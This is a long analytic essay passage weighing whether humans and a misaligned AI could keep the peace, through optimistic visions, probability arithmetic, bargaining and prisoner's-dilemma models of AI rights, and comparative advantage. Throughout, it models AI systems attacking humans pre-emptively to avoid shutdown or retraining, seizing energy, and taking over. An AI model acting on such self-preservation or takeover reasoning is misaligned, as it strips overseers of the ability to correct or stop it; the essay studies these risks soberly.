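Prominent people in AI have described hopeful futures, and readers sometimes take these descriptions as answers to the worry that AI will act against human interests. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) what powerful AI could do for health, prosperity and peace. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. In a talk in Las Vegas that August, Hinton suggested that we should want AI to feel towards us as a mother feels towards her baby. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom wrote about living with conscious software in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021).

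| Author | What he or they assume | What he or they argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Powerful AI arrives fairly soon and is aligned | It could speed up progress enormously within 5 to 10 years |
| Altman | People can solve alignment, and society can adapt as fast as AI improves | Life would stay recognisable while intelligence and energy became abundant |
| Hinton | Engineers can find a way to make AI care about people | Researchers should aim for care instead of dominance |
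| Shulman and Bostrom | Humans still have a say over institutions and over which digital minds exist | A division of resources could be very good for both sides |

Amodei openly assumes that AI is aligned. He describes a world in which "everything goes right", and says that with systems that don't share our aims, "we're back to talking about risks". He then asks what would still slow down millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Cells and animals take time to grow, some data doesn't exist yet, and clinical trials have rules. He concludes that progress would be fast but not instant. This is a serious attempt to show that the benefits are realistic if AI is aligned.

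Amodei never offered the essay as reassurance, and he begins it by saying that risks are the only thing standing between us and a good future. In January 2026 he published a much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it a sequel written to jar people and set out the dangers, but reports that he remains optimistic that humans will get through. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. The earlier essay lacked remedies, and readers can't judge whether the good future is achievable without knowing what someone would do to get there.

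Altman proposes solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. To explain why alignment matters, he gives the example of social media feeds, which are very good at keeping people scrolling and bad at serving their long-term interests. But he doesn't say how to align a superintelligence, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do it.

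Hinton's comparison is different because it starts from a real case. He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Van Inwagen accepts this kind of inference from the actual to the possible, so the example does show that intelligence needn't bring domination. But it doesn't settle whether AI could come to care about humans. Evolution gave mothers their instincts, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could do the same for a machine. Even if AI did care about us, people who value human autonomy may not want to be in the position of babies, who have very little say over their own lives, and humans, unlike babies, might never grow out of that position.

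Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. If the machines' welfare counts, they should apparently get everything, but that would ruin humans. If humans instead kept one part in 10,000 and digital minds got the rest, someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the machines everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because an economy with digital minds could be so much larger than today's.

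This is an ingenious argument that peace could be desirable from both points of view. It gives much less reason to think that either side would agree to the division or stick to it, and Shulman and Bostrom don't claim otherwise. They warn that respecting digital minds naively could be disastrous for humanity. For instance, if software can copy itself in minutes, giving every mind one vote would soon leave humans with a tiny share of the votes.

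These papers can reasonably leave alignment or enforcement aside, since no paper can discuss everything. But pessimists expect things to go wrong in those areas, so a reader who treats any of these peaceful futures as evidence that the risk is small has assumed the disputed part without an argument.

### Six conditions at 80% each

A peaceful future can also look more likely than it is because each of its conditions seems likely. Consider a story that needs six things to go right:

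1. Developers find a reliable way to give powerful AI goals that are compatible with human welfare.
2. The leading developers use it, even if it is slow or expensive.
3. Nobody else builds a dangerous system first.
4. No small group uses obedient AI to seize power.
5. Ordinary people keep an income and some political influence once machines do most of the work.
6. The arrangement survives the arrival of still more powerful systems.

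Suppose, for illustration, that the first condition has an 80% chance of holding, and that each later one has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones hold. The chance that the first two both hold is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that all six hold is about 26%, so a story that needs all six would probably be false even though each step is likely.

| Chance of each condition, given the earlier ones | Chance that all six hold |
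|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

To be 90% confident in the whole story, you would need to be about 98.3% confident in each step.

The words "given the earlier ones" matter because, if all you know is that each condition has an 80% chance on its own, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is high if the same things make all six succeed. This may be partly true of AI, since a government that can stop reckless developers is probably also better placed to stop a coup. An optimist can therefore reasonably argue that the later numbers should be higher than 80%.

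A pessimist can also misuse the calculation, making any story look hopeless by splitting its conditions into smaller pieces and giving each piece an 80% chance. But describing a condition in more detail doesn't make it harder to meet. If developers have an 80% chance of solving alignment, and we divide that task into two equally difficult stages, each stage has a chance of about 89%.

The 26% is only the probability of reaching peace by this particular route. Things might still turn out well if one of the conditions failed. If there were a 30% chance of peace in that case, the total would be about 48%. Cappelen and colleagues try to estimate the chances of several such survival stories, each a specific way humanity could survive.

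### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this even among professional forecasters (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone, but 0.47% for the suspension and the invasion together.

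Adding an event had more than tripled the estimate. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself, but the two averages can't both be right. Mentioning the invasion presumably gave people a reason for the break that they wouldn't have thought of on their own. If so, the lower estimate may have been the mistaken one, and a story can sometimes correct an estimate that was too low. A reader of Amodei or Altman might likewise discover a way for things to go well that they had overlooked. They should then raise their estimate of the chance of peace in general, but still consider the detailed version less likely than peace in general.

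Sometimes imagining an event seems to be enough to make people think it more likely, even when they have learned nothing new about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter win more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll found a similar effect when he asked people to imagine a good or bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team.

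Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended this to events in people's own lives in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982). People who had imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, thought it more likely to happen to them. The researchers then told some homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined using it subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about it. The difference is large, but it comes from one product in one town, and subscribing depends on what people want as well as what they expect.

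Later experiments only partly support this account. Ariel Levi and John Pryor (1987) asked students to imagine who would win a presidential debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Imagining a result had little effect by itself, but imagining reasons for it changed their predictions. That doesn't fit Carroll's explanation very well, and it suggests that stories persuade mainly by explaining why something would happen. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Imagining it made them think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle pain, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. So a future may also seem improbable just because it is hard to picture.

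The basic finding that people often judge "A and B" more likely than A alone has held up well. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known version, 85% of respondents judged that Linda, described as outspoken and concerned with social justice, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics have argued that people misread the question, and that the error becomes less common when researchers ask about frequencies. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) tested such explanations again with more than a thousand participants and still found the error, but they didn't repeat the test on professional forecasters.

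Van Inwagen is right that a sketchy story can hide an impossibility, so anyone who describes a future needs detail to show that it makes sense. But that detail also makes the story less probable, even though it may make it more convincing. It helps to ask what each detail is for. An account of how developers could check a system's goals gives critics something to test. A family picnic beside a lake that robots have cleaned makes the future more attractive without giving any reason to expect it.

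The same effect applies to stories of catastrophe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and eventually destroys humanity. They present it as an illustration and don't expect events to follow that course. But a reader may find extinction more likely after following the story, even though each added step makes that particular story less likely. If the same reader then reads *Machines of Loving Grace*, a good future may seem more likely as well. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of those impressions may need correcting.

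## Would self-interest keep humans and AI at peace?

Stories about a peaceful future often don't explain why a powerful AI would keep the peace. One possible reason is self-interest, because war wastes resources and trade is profitable. If so, peace could be likely even if AI is misaligned and doesn't care about humans.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

The bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995, is political scientists' standard explanation for why most conflicts don't end in violence. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI.

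Suppose two sides want the same pot of resources. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole pot, but fighting destroys part of it. If a war would destroy 20% of the pot, the winner would take the remaining 80%. With a 50% chance of winning, each side expects 0.5 × 80% = 40% from war. Both sides therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40%, such as 50–50 or 55–45, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

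More generally, if one side wins with probability p and war destroys a share d of the pot, that side will accept anything above p(1 − d), and its opponent will accept anything above (1 − p)(1 − d). The two minimums add up to 1 − d, which leaves d to share out. So the bargaining range equals the share that war would destroy, however unequal the two sides are.

The terms of the peace depend on who is stronger. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and AI had a 90% chance of winning, AI could expect 72% of the original total from war and humans 8%. Any deal that both preferred to war would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. That would be peace, but it would be coexistence in the full sense only if total resources grew so much that a small share was worth more than everything people have now.

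Peace may also require humans to give something up. AI systems own nothing at present, so a misaligned AI that expected 40% from a war would prefer war to the status quo. There would be a peaceful deal better than war, but someone would have to offer it.

Wars happen even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Sometimes they disagree about who would win, so each holds out for too much. Sometimes they face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer a bargain but it fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later.

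### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue for letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument centres on a commitment problem. They consider AI of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours. Such a system is too strong for people to control reliably, but too weak to win a war without significant losses.

In the model, humans and AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. Humans can attack without violence, by shutting a system down or retraining it to have different goals. AI attacks by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Since a partial attack would invite retaliation, each attacker tries to disable its opponent permanently.

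| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If AI ignores humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. So whatever AI does, humans do better by attacking, and the same is true for AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium.

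Salib and Goldstein argue that ownership gives humans a reason to attack an AI that isn't bothering them. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. The law lets the owner delete the first AI, and an AI that can plan will anticipate this.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, and that order assumes that winning frees up resources, fighting destroys some, and striking first is better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein admit that the starting point could be a different game, including one in which peace is already an equilibrium. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Using the hardest case is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it doesn't show that conflict is the default. Their later claim that rights would not make conflict more likely relies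 on this choice, because in their model conflict without rights is practically certain.

Several obvious remedies fail in this model. Threatening AI with punishment adds no deterrence if it already expects humans to shut it down. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. Humans would still make AI work mostly for them, but they would have to leave AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back. They would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better by leaving AI alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans, they can give AI 1,500 and keep 3,500. If the attack is worth 3,999, no transfer works, because the two minimums add up to 4,000. Whatever AI gains from this right comes out of humans' share, so humans would always be tempted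 to take it back.

### Trade as a way out

Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might want computing power for its own projects, and people might want a new vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side received its half first could refuse to deliver in return, so neither would make the deal. If courts punish breaches, both do better by keeping the bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, each side gets 3 from a completed deal and 1 if there is no deal.

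Contracts would be of little use to an AI if its owner could confiscate its pay or destroy it for refusing an offer, so the proposal also includes property rights and the right to sue for harm. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and pursue their own goals.

Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine even though they can't enforce a promise not to overthrow the courts. The two sides can also make such contracts repeatedly, but they can fight for everything only once. A successful attacker gets 5,000 and the game ends. A trader gets 3 a round for as long as trade continues, so its total passes 5,000 in round 1,667. If trade lasts at least that long, it yields more than conquest, so each side has a reason to leave the other alone without having promised to.

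Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Trade doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were trading partners before they fought in 1914, but the evidence suggests that the mechanism is real. It is much less clear whether it would carry over to AI. The model holds only if people keep having something that AI wants to buy and the balance of power stays roughly where it is. Salib and Goldstein defend the first condition by appealing to comparative advantage.

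### What if the future counts for less?

The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on valuing a trade in the distant future as much as a trade today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say that they ignore discounting, and that including it would generally "simply mean more iterations were required". They also leave it out of the three-round game in their appendix.

The footnote is right only if the discounting is very mild. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

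3 / (1 − δ).

The total exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, it never exceeds 3,000, no matter how many rounds the two sides play.

Even a perfectly patient AI would have to discount future trade if that trade might end. Humans could repeal the AI's rights, or a competitor could take over its business. A 0.1% chance in each round that trade stops for good has the same effect as a discount factor (δ) of 0.999.

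This requirement is harder to meet the longer a round lasts. If the two sides trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 means that the future loses about 20% of its value each year, so even a rather impatient AI could prefer peace. If a round takes a year, the future can lose only 0.06% of its value each year, and few human institutions are secure enough to offer that. Roughly, for peace to be preferable, a year's gains from trade, as a percentage of what conquest would bring, must exceed the yearly discount rate. Nobody knows either figure for a future AI, and Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic.

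The model also makes peace look safer than it is by setting an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever it strikes, as if the attack cancelled everything it had earned before. That is the only reason the 1,667th round looks like a turning point. A real AI that had earned 5,001 by trading could presumably attack, take the prize and keep much of that wealth. It would compare the prize with the trade still to come, just as it would have on the first day, so a long history of profitable trade wouldn't by itself make an attack less tempting.

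The three-round game in the appendix stays peaceful only because an attacker loses its earlier earnings. Each side gets 4 a round from cooperating, or 12 in total, while a one-sided attack brings 10. If an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned by the last round, attacking would add 10 and trading only 4, so it would attack. Its opponent would foresee this and attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning both would attack in the first. The main model can avoid this problem because it has no known last round, but only if future trade is valuable enough.

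### A peace that depends on trust

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than conquest. The AI rights they propose would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare instead, so each wants to stay only if the others will.

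In the same way, humans and AI each want to cooperate if the other will. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since its payoff is 1,000 if it attacks and nothing if it keeps trading.

We can work out how much trust peace requires. Let C be the value of lasting cooperation to each side, and p the probability that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is worth pC on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Cooperating is better only if

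p > 1,000 / (C − 4,000).

| Value of lasting cooperation (C) | Rounds of trade needed, without discounting | Required chance that the other side cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 4,667 | 10% |

When trade is only slightly more valuable than conquest, each side needs to be almost certain that the other will choose peace. The model then shows that peace is possible, but gives hardly any reason to expect it. If cooperation is worth 14,000, even quite suspicious opponents should choose peace.

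Self-interest can keep the peace only if each side is confident enough that the other will cooperate. If humans distrust an AI that would have cooperated, they may attack it. If the AI expects that attack, it may attack first, even though neither side wanted a war.

Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains from long-run trade would be astronomical, so very little trust would be needed. They add that cooperation is "risk-dominant", which in a game like this means it is the better choice if the other side is thought equally likely to cooperate or attack. In the main model, that is true once C is above 6,000. In the appendix, the two choices tie, because cooperating brings 12 or 0 and attacking brings 10 or 2, so both average 6. Their optimism therefore depends on how large the gains are.

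They also think law can create trust. If humans grant rights early, while AI is still too weak to threaten anyone, they give up the chance to take everything it produces, which would signal that they mean to cooperate. This might well reassure AI, but humans would still have to decide whether to trust AI in return. They could learn as little about a weak system's goals from its peaceful trade as they can from a chatbot's helpfulness today.

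Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI rights early is fairly safe because, if an AI did something terrifying, people would unite against it and the rights would probably not stop them. But rights that people would drop after a scare are less reassuring to a well-behaved AI, which might suffer for what another system had done.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper by other writers, also models humans and AI as two players and reaches similar results. If AI would do at least as well by confronting humans as by leaving them alone, conflict is the only equilibrium. If AI would do worse by confronting them, it cooperates as long as humans trust it.

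The philosopher Totschnig (2025) goes further and argues that even a well-disposed humanity and a well-disposed AI could end up at war, because each could destroy the other. He also uses a stag hunt, and concludes that humanity's best option is to surrender first if there is a moderate chance that the AI means well. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, find this far too pessimistic. They object that a game with one turn and two options leaves out everything humans could do beforehand to show they are willing to cooperate. They suggest that each side could learn what to expect of the other from a publicly negotiated constitution.

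Salib and Goldstein's game has many turns, so part of this objection doesn't apply to it. But an attack in their model is total and final, which makes every mistake about the other side's intentions fatal. Real opponents can often respond to a small provocation with a small punishment, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes.

Humans could also reduce the need for trust by making an AI attack less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over. Suppose this cut the value of a one-sided AI attack from 5,000 to 3,000. With C at 6,000, AI would then choose peace if it thought humans were at least 25% likely to cooperate, down from 50%. But a better off-switch also makes it easier for humans to strike first, so AI might think them less likely to cooperate.

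Some experts worry that AI rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and that legal systems have ways of balancing them. That may be a good answer for courts, but an AI deciding whether to attack would still have to guess how they would rule.

### When each side expects to win

All these calculations assume that both sides agree on each side's chance of winning. In the earlier example, war destroyed 20% of the pot and each side had a 50% chance of winning. If each instead believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 56% of the pot from war. Together they want at least 112%, so no split can satisfy both. With 20% destruction, the bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

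Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it is unusually likely between humans and AI. Countries that go to war have often fought before and know roughly what weapons the other has, but nobody has fought a war against AI. Nobody can calculate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and engineers can't read its plans from its inner workings. It is also unclear which weapons would matter, since biological weapons, for example, might not affect software.

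These are good reasons to think that the outcome would be hard to predict, but humans and AI could still agree on the odds, just as two people who have no idea how a coin will land can agree that the chance of heads is 50%. Goldstein recognises this objection and gives further reasons to expect humans and AI to reach different estimates. They may analyse the same evidence differently, and each may exaggerate its own strength to get a better deal. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than a tool.

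Overconfidence could lead to war. If humans were certain of victory, they would expect 80% from war and would offer AI less than 20%. An AI that thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning would then rather fight.

But mistakes can also make peace easier. If each side thought it would probably lose, both would settle for less and the bargaining range would grow. So Goldstein's argument works only if the errors tend towards overconfidence. He gives some reason to expect this of humans, but very little to expect it of AI.

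The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides could disagree about who would win and still both prefer peace. If fighting would destroy half of everything, two sides that were each certain of winning would each expect to end up with half of the original total, so an even split would be just enough to satisfy them. This helps only if both sides expect that much destruction. An AI that thought it could win without destroying much would have less reason to compromise.

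Better information should make this kind of war less likely. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that would matter in a conflict, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a general right to privacy. But honest disclosure is difficult between enemies. For example, if an AI revealed a flaw in a power grid to prove its strength, humans could repair the flaw.

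### Limits that both sides can recognise

A war is less terrible if both sides hold back. Enemies have often refrained from using poison gas or nuclear weapons, and in the Korean War the United States and China confined their fighting to Korea. Such limits can work without a formal agreement if each side expects the other to respect them.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with what are now called focal points, options that stand out so clearly that people can settle on them without talking. If several people are offered a prize for all silently choosing the same number above zero, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on a whole class of weapons can also stand out. "No gas" works as a limit, but "some gas" wouldn't, because neither side would know how much the other had in mind.

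Goldstein models the choice of whether to limit a war as another stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. A clear focal point can give each side that confidence.

Goldstein argues that many of the usual focal points would be missing in a war with AI. They tend to work when each side has something similar to lose. A country may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own, but AI may have no cities and no civilians. Its data centres may be in human cities, so people might have no obvious way to attack it without killing other people. Even "tit for tat", the rule of treating others as they have treated you, is hard to follow when neither side can respond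 in kind.

He suggests creating the missing similarities. Humans could give AI its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Or they could publish a price list, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, that matches each human city with a particular cluster of computers. These proposals sound strange, and a price list would work only if AI valued its computers roughly as much as we value our cities. He also recommends an agreed distinction between civilian and military AI, which seems much easier to imagine.

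Without focal points, a war between humans and AI would probably be worse, but not necessarily more likely. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war gives both sides more to gain from a deal. But a small clash of the kind two countries might have contained could grow into a total war that neither side would have chosen.

### Are there really two players?

The argument so far has treated humans and AI as if each were a single decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein defend this assumption for AI. They say that millions of copies with the same goals might act together, and that the first system of this kind might discourage investment in others. That is possible, but they also describe several companies racing to build such systems, so the first one could soon have rivals.

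Humanity is hard to treat as a single actor, and Salib and Goldstein's own explanation of the conflict depends on humans being divided. A company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the benefit of replacing it, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. So the company may attack even when humanity as a whole would do better with peace. AI rights are partly an attempt to prevent this by binding owners, courts and police to the same rules. But a law passed in one country doesn't bind a company or an army in another.

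Suppose 20 governments and companies could each start a war with AI, and each is 99% likely to hold back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is about 82%. With 100 such actors, it is about 37%. If lasting cooperation is worth 6,000, AI needs that chance to be above 50%, so it would trade with 20 actors but attack with 100, even though each is almost certainly peaceful. This is too pessimistic if AI could survive an attack by one of them and punish only the attacker, as countries often do.

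Leaders may also have reasons for war that their people don't share. Goldstein notes that AI would make a convenient scapegoat for lost jobs. He compares this with the view that Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract people from trouble at home. Such a leader may gain from a war that leaves the country much worse off, so a bargaining range between humans and AI as groups wouldn't prevent it.

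Having many AI systems might help keep the peace. *Against Coercion* (2026), which defends legal personhood and property rights for AI, considers the objection that a superintelligence might stop cooperating once it had them. It answers in part that AI systems would need the law to protect them from each other as well as from humans. An AI that helped destroy the legal order would lose that protection from its rivals.

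That is a good reason for AI systems to want some legal order, but not necessarily one that includes us. Goldstein describes how they might build their own, starting with strikes and shared research and moving on to police forces and taxes. They could then protect each other without human courts. He suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they would find it harder to act together. But that could also make peace harder to negotiate, because humans would have to win each system's trust separately.

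## Would a powerful AI have reason to keep humans?

Trade can restrain a misaligned AI only while people have something it wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to sell long after machines do every job better. If they are wrong, peace would need another basis, and the usual suggestion is that AI might care about us slightly or have no reason to fight us.

### What an hour of human work is worth

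The case for lasting trade depends on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do it than its trading partner would, even if it is worse at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

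Now suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 50 units of maintenance on its own computers, and a human can produce 1 unit of research or 2 of maintenance. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up 2 units of research for each unit of maintenance it does, while the human gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the human does the maintenance and the AI gives the human between half a unit and 2 units of research in return for each unit. If they trade one for one, the human ends the hour with 2 units of research instead of 1, and the AI gives up 2 units of research instead of the 4 it would have lost by doing the maintenance itself.

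By the same numbers, an hour of human work is worth at most 4 units of research to the AI, because the AI could do that work itself in about two and a half minutes and would give up only that much research. But the human also needs land, food and energy, which the AI could use for research. Trade gives the AI a reason to keep the human alive only if those resources would yield it less than 4 units of research for each hour the human works (the upkeep condition). The AI would also lose something in a fight, but that protects people because they can resist, not because they are useful.

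The condition is stricter than it looks, because people need upkeep even when they aren't working. For someone who works 8 hours a day, it holds only if the AI spends less than about 1.3 units on each of the day's 24 hours of upkeep. If the worker also supports a child or an elderly parent, the limit falls to about 0.7. Any pay beyond upkeep must also come out of the 4 units.

Comparative advantage can last forever even if the upkeep condition fails. Suppose the AI becomes twice as good at everything, and so gets twice as much from the same land and energy. Its relative productivity across tasks hasn't changed, so a human hour is still worth 4 units of research. But the resources that keep the human alive are now worth twice as much to the AI. The table assumes that upkeep starts at 1.5 units for each hour worked.

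| What the AI can produce in an hour | Most that a human hour is worth to it | What the human's upkeep would yield it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 research or 50 maintenance | 4 | 1.5 |
| 200 research or 100 maintenance | 4 | 3 |
| 400 research or 200 maintenance | 4 | 6 |
| 400 research or 50 maintenance | 16 | 6 |

In the third row, the AI would do better without the human. In the last row, the human is safe again, because the AI has improved at research but not at maintenance. So people's safety depends on whether AI keeps improving at the jobs they do, not just at other jobs.

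Salib and Goldstein mention some economic history that looks more like the last row. As farms and factories became more efficient in the twentieth century, their share of the economy shrank, and spending shifted towards work that machines couldn't speed up. Economists call this a Baumol effect. It could make human work more valuable as AI advances, though Salib and Goldstein say it is hard to predict whether it will. This history also comes from a period when many jobs still needed people, so it is weak evidence about machines that can do every job.

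### What the AI runs short of

Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be limited by computer chips or energy, and Salib and Goldstein think a lot depends on which of the two it is.

If the AI is short of energy, people are using up what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would then fail, because the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of chips, people are in a much better position, since nobody needs chips to stay alive. For example, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers would always have a use for more computing time, because there are infinitely many primes. It could hire people to look after its servers, freeing its chips for mathematics, in exchange for energy or vaccine formulas, which it could easily provide.

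As long as chips are scarcer than energy or land, keeping humans uses almost nothing the AI is short of, however clever it becomes. But chip factories run on energy and materials, and an AI that outperforms people at every job could presumably build more factories until energy or land ran short instead. Salib and Goldstein show that trade could continue indefinitely, but they don't argue that chips will stay scarcer than energy.

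They also suggest that people may remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than expected. Training data may be hard to get for certain jobs, and robots may be clumsier than human hands. An AI trained on human writing might also come to prefer that humans do certain things. But they expect people to lose their outright advantages eventually. Trade in resources that people already own would also end once people had traded those resources away.

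### Sunlight, horses and wages

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system would not lead a superintelligence to leave us alone. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that share of its energy by leaving a gap for us. He compares this to Bernard Arnault giving away about $77, the same share of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who wants it, even though he would barely notice the loss.

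People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic of comparative advantage, which he illustrates with hot dogs and buns, but objects that it assumes both parties go on existing. Comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work can be worth less than the hay it eats.

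A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage shows only that two parties who can each make something the other wants do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. It doesn't rule out that one could do better by killing the other and taking its property.

Yudkowsky also points out that Europeans took Native Americans' land instead of getting rich by trading peacefully with them. Someone in the LessWrong discussion disputes the idea that the two sides hardly traded. But if they did trade a good deal, the example is more worrying, because the trade didn't protect the weaker side's land.

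These arguments refute the claim that trade must protect us, but trade still might, since the upkeep condition could hold for some time. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use their sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight. That seems right for a machine that can enclose the Sun, but much less obvious for one that has no solar collectors on the field a farmer is using.

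The same problem arises in economic writing about what people will earn. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* expects AI to make human judgement more valuable in many professions, but warns that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose an hour of the AI's time in the example costs $500. An employer would pay a person at most $20 for an hour's maintenance, because the AI could do the same work for $20. If cheaper chips cut the price of AI time to $50, that maximum falls to $2. The person is as skilled as before and still has a comparative advantage, but can't live on the wage unless food has become much cheaper too. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also uses horses to argue that a market wage can fall below subsistence.

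Even *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, which takes the optimistic side, agrees that comparative advantage guarantees humans work but not enough pay to live on. It describes its case for good wages as plausible and supported by history, not as a mathematical deduction. Part of that case is that humans will own the AI systems and spend the profits on things other humans make. This part is weaker if AI systems own property themselves, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

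People could survive low wages if they had other income. Retired people live on savings and pensions, and everyone might one day live on a share of what machines produce. But the machines would then have to respect people's property for some reason other than needing their work.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about a superintelligence that tries to get as much as it can. In his economic model, it stops short of taking everything in three situations. If people can flee to rival AI systems, each system has to treat them well enough to keep them. If one AI rules everyone, it gains when they produce more, like an autocrat who lives on taxes. And an AI with no long-term stake may still pay for work, because people can withhold future output.

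But all this assumes that the AI would gain more from what people produce than from using their land for something else. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands had lived on their tenants' rents for generations, but in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries many evicted their tenants because sheep farming was more profitable.

### Why we don't trade with ants

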